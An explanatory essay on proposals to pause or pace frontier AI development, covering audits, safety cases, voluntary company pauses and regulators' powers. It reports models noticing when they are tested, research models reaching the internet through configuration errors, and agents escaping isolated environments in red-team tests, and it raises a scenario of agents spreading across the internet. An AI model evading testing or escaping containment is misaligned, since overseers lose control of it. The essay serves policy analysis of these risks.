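Part of the case is that auditors have no accepted test of safety. An inspector can certify a lift because engineers know what load a cable will bear, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a model that may be more capable than its examiners. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Showing this is harder still when models recognise tests. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that outside testers found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time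 that it was being tested.

Some harms also cannot be undone once detected. Senator Bernie Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

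The lack of a test is a good reason for caution, but it does not show how likely a disaster is. A ban on superintelligence would also have to set a limit below superintelligence, because a developer may not know in advance which training run will produce it. Legislators would have to choose that limit using the same poor measurements that make audits unreliable.

### The case against stopping

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg told AI companies to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the same report, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that a regulator with a kill switch would be a single point of failure, and that large companies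 would end up writing the rules.

Writers who accept some oversight have made more detailed arguments. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* calls a permanent block on powerful models unworkable, because China's best models are only months behind and anyone can download most of them. It also argues that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and releasing the models suddenly would cause chaos. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, opposes a licensing body because it would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses. But Ball thinks leaving companies alone is unlikely to work, and wants private organisations to verify companies' safety claims.

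If companies stopped building stronger models, people would lose only future benefits, since, as Rodriguez points out, they could keep using today's models. Those future benefits still matter to anyone who is ill now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

How much of its lead a country would lose by halting depends on how long the halt lasts and who else joins. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. A year-long halt by American companies alone could use up all of it, while a six-week delay would use between an eighth and a quarter. Westover thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress follows American work and would slow if that work did. The objection is strong against a long halt by one country, but much weaker against a short delay or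 a halt that China also joins.

### Letting oversight set the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories and quotes their central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports that they were asking for the means to slow down if it becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

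In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims behind the request: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to handle the risk. They reply to sceptics of any of these claims that governments can prepare now with measures that would cost little if the fears proved exaggerated.

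In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says companies should slow down now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with governments such as China's. Companies could keep training models, but they would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

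In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. They could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could block training or release if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds, so it is hard to tell how often his law would stop a company.

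Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI criticized the plan, telling TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Other critics think the company behind the plan wants its competitors to wait.

The lead lawmakers behind three state frontier AI laws don't think such laws are enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged AI companies to agree on a common pace, and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe caused by the race between companies.

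### When is detection after release early enough?

For many harms, a system can go on sale before anyone knows all its faults if someone notices a fault soon and can stop it from spreading. It also matters whether the victims can recover what they lost.

| Harm | How it spreads | What can someone do after detecting it? | Is that early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit software treats a group unfairly | One applicant at a time | The bank switches it off and reviews old decisions | Usually |
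| Triage software underrates heart attacks | One patient at a time | The hospital switches it off, but the dead stay dead | Only after careful testing and with close monitoring |
| A hosted model writes attack code | As fast as attackers can use it | The provider closes accounts but can't recall the code | Partly, if defenders had access first |
| A downloadable model helps someone make a dangerous germ | Beyond the developer's reach | The developer can't recall the copies | No |
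| Agents copy themselves onto outside computers | Possibly faster each day | Perhaps nothing, if staff can't find every copy | No |

How much faster monitoring helps depends on how quickly the harm grows. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare break-in. If a fault causes the same amount of damage every day, halving the delay halves the damage. But if the damage doubles every week, it grows about 230-fold in 55 days and only about 15-fold in half that time. Faster monitoring helps far more in that case, though even a good monitor may be too late.

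For a triage tool or a credit score, the intermediate tools make a general pause unnecessary. They cannot replace a halt for the last two cases in the table if a model has those abilities. Nobody has shown that a current model could escape and spread beyond recovery. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. That is a forecast, but it would be dangerous to test it by waiting for the first such case.

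Rules that apply only from release would not have covered the incidents of summer 2026, which involved models that developers were still building or testing. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) therefore argues for regulating development itself. This argument supports controls on training and testing as much as it supports a pause.

### Who would check a pause?

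A company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies score 3 points each in any month when both slow down, and 1 each when both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Each company scores more that month by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

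Outside evaluators can change that result. Suppose two companies each agree to slow down for as long as evaluators confirm that the other is doing so. Over a year, two honest companies score 36 points each. A company that cheats scores 4 points a month until the evaluators catch it, and 1 point a month after that, because its rival starts racing too. If they catch it after one month, it ends the year with 15 points. A company would gain by cheating only if it went undetected for more than eight months.

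The points are invented, and the calculation leaves out companies that never joined the agreement. The calculation also fails if a short secret lead is decisive, as it might be if a model could build ever better successors. But it explains why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace.

Enforcing a complete halt would take only some of the auditors' skills, because inspectors would have to find any large training run but not judge whether the resulting model was safe. However, they would need to cover every company capable of such a run, including those in countries that distrust each other. That would take the very high assurance of AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues did not expect before late 2027.

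Partial restrictions are harder to check. Anthropic now requires a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on future models, except for safety work. An auditor could check this only with access to records of which model wrote which code. Westover prefers stronger limits, such as a six-month wait or a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but someone would still have to examine a company's computing records to check them.

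Ending a pause would again require safety evaluators. The 2025 signatories would wait until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe, and scientists could hardly agree on that without tests that do not yet exist. A pause can give researchers time to develop these tests, but only if someone funds the work and researchers can still study capable models.

### A pause with a trigger

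In a conditional pause, work continues until a particular finding stops it. The rule has to specify the finding, who decides whether it has occurred, what work must stop, and the conditions for starting again. For example, training might stop if an agent gets out of its testing environment and resume once an outside evaluator confirms the repair.

The rule can also require proof of safety before work continues. OpenAI has proposed using safety cases to do this for frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

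The burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose a developer may tolerate at most one dangerous failure in a million requests, and its model has completed 3,000 trials without one. If auditors must prove that the model is dangerous, they have no evidence and the developer can continue. If the developer must prove that the model is safe, it has to stop until it has much better evidence, because the trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

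Westover thinks safety cases are the wrong basis for pacing AI development at present. A company that promises to stop when a model becomes dangerous may recognize the danger too late. A rule about deployment also doesn't address theft, because a rival could steal the recipe for a dangerous model that the developer never releases. Since nobody knows what a sound safety case for such a model would look like, companies under commercial pressure will probably get weak ones accepted.

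Legislators could answer the first objection by setting the trigger well before the danger point and applying it to training as well as release. This is hard to do because no one can measure how far a model is from that point. Even METR could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A fixed waiting period requires no such measurement, but it delays harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

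Another weakness of voluntary triggers is that the company can change them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI changed its rules in 2025, writing that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable requirements.

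Both companies have a reasonable concern, since a careful developer that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But these exceptions apply when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to take risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI now wants mandatory national safety requirements. Rules that bind every American developer would remove part of the excuse, but companies could still cite competition from China.

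### What happened when companies did stop

Companies have stopped some of their own work in 2026 despite these pressures.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unreleased model reached outside systems during cyber tests | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access | No incident, according to Amodei |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models |
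| Length | Two weeks for the first; the large run stayed on hold until 28 August | 11 days | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for releases |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Position in early December | Resumed | Resumed on 1 October | Still in force |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the August pause, and OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer. For the September pause, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, but a pause of 11 days that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September.

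During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and now trains its frontier models without internet access. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful if people know what to look for. The evidence that the problem is solved is weaker, because OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

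Anthropic's delay is longer and began without an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress is too slow by January. But Anthropic's October share prospectus described the postponement as protection against theft of its models, and some critics think the company missed its schedule and is presenting the delay as restraint. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is for safety, so embedded evaluators could check this too.

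None of these pauses stopped the industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November, must also manage Wall Street's expectations. The pauses show that companies can stop for days or weeks at their own expense, but not that they would stop for a year.

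### Who can force a company to stop?

The European Commission has the clearest power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has let it require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents but does not appear to have ordered either to restrict a model. The Commission could keep a model out of the EU much more easily than it could halt a training run outside the EU.

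American states rely mainly on financial penalties for frontier developers, and the Illinois and New York laws do not take effect until January. California was able to suspend Cruise because driverless cars need a permit, but frontier models do not need a comparable permit.

A company's board can stop anything the company does. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published in October 2025, OpenAI's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the company's ordinary risk rules would allow it. As far as outsiders can tell, managers ordered the pauses of 2026 and no board overruled them. Directors answer to investors, who lose money when a release is late.

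The clearest forced stop came in mid-June, when the US government, which had no AI safety law to use, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Mint reports that the order covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic saw no way to comply except by blocking everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic adjusted the model's safeguards. This shows that a government can quickly cut off access to a hosted model. But officials seemed to improvise the rules, so other developers could learn little about what would get their own models blocked.

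Several proposals would link examinations to a power to block AI development or release. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training as well as release. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, supports many of his ideas but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one bill, an industry draft that would let the government block dangerous models only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Another federal bill, GAAIA, would go further than the Illinois audit by having licensed auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* finds nothing in the bill's current text that would force a company to follow the auditors' advice.

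### Can a weak audit make things worse?

Westover warns that companies may continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval". An audit might block half of all dangerous models, but companies might then release the models that pass to twice as many people. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the total harm would be the same as with no audit. If legislators also dropped plans for stricter rules because the audits seemed to work, the public would be worse off than with no audit.

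Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review with no consequences is not meaningful oversight. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's call for independently audited risk reports, but he doubts that audits will have any force and expects that a company could satisfy the letter of such a rule without changing much.

Defenders of audits can reply that a pause would need people who know how to inspect an AI company, and that people can learn this only by doing it. Some audits do provide this experience. When METR examined Anthropic's training and computing data, its staff gained experience they could use to look for a forbidden training run. Auditors don't learn this from New York City's bias audits of hiring software. If governments want audits to prepare for a possible pause, they have to require auditors to examine computing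 records and internal use of models, and keep those auditors employed between emergencies.

The charge of false confidence is also weaker when auditors admit what they don't know. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that treated this answer as a failed audit would have delayed the release until OpenAI had better evidence.
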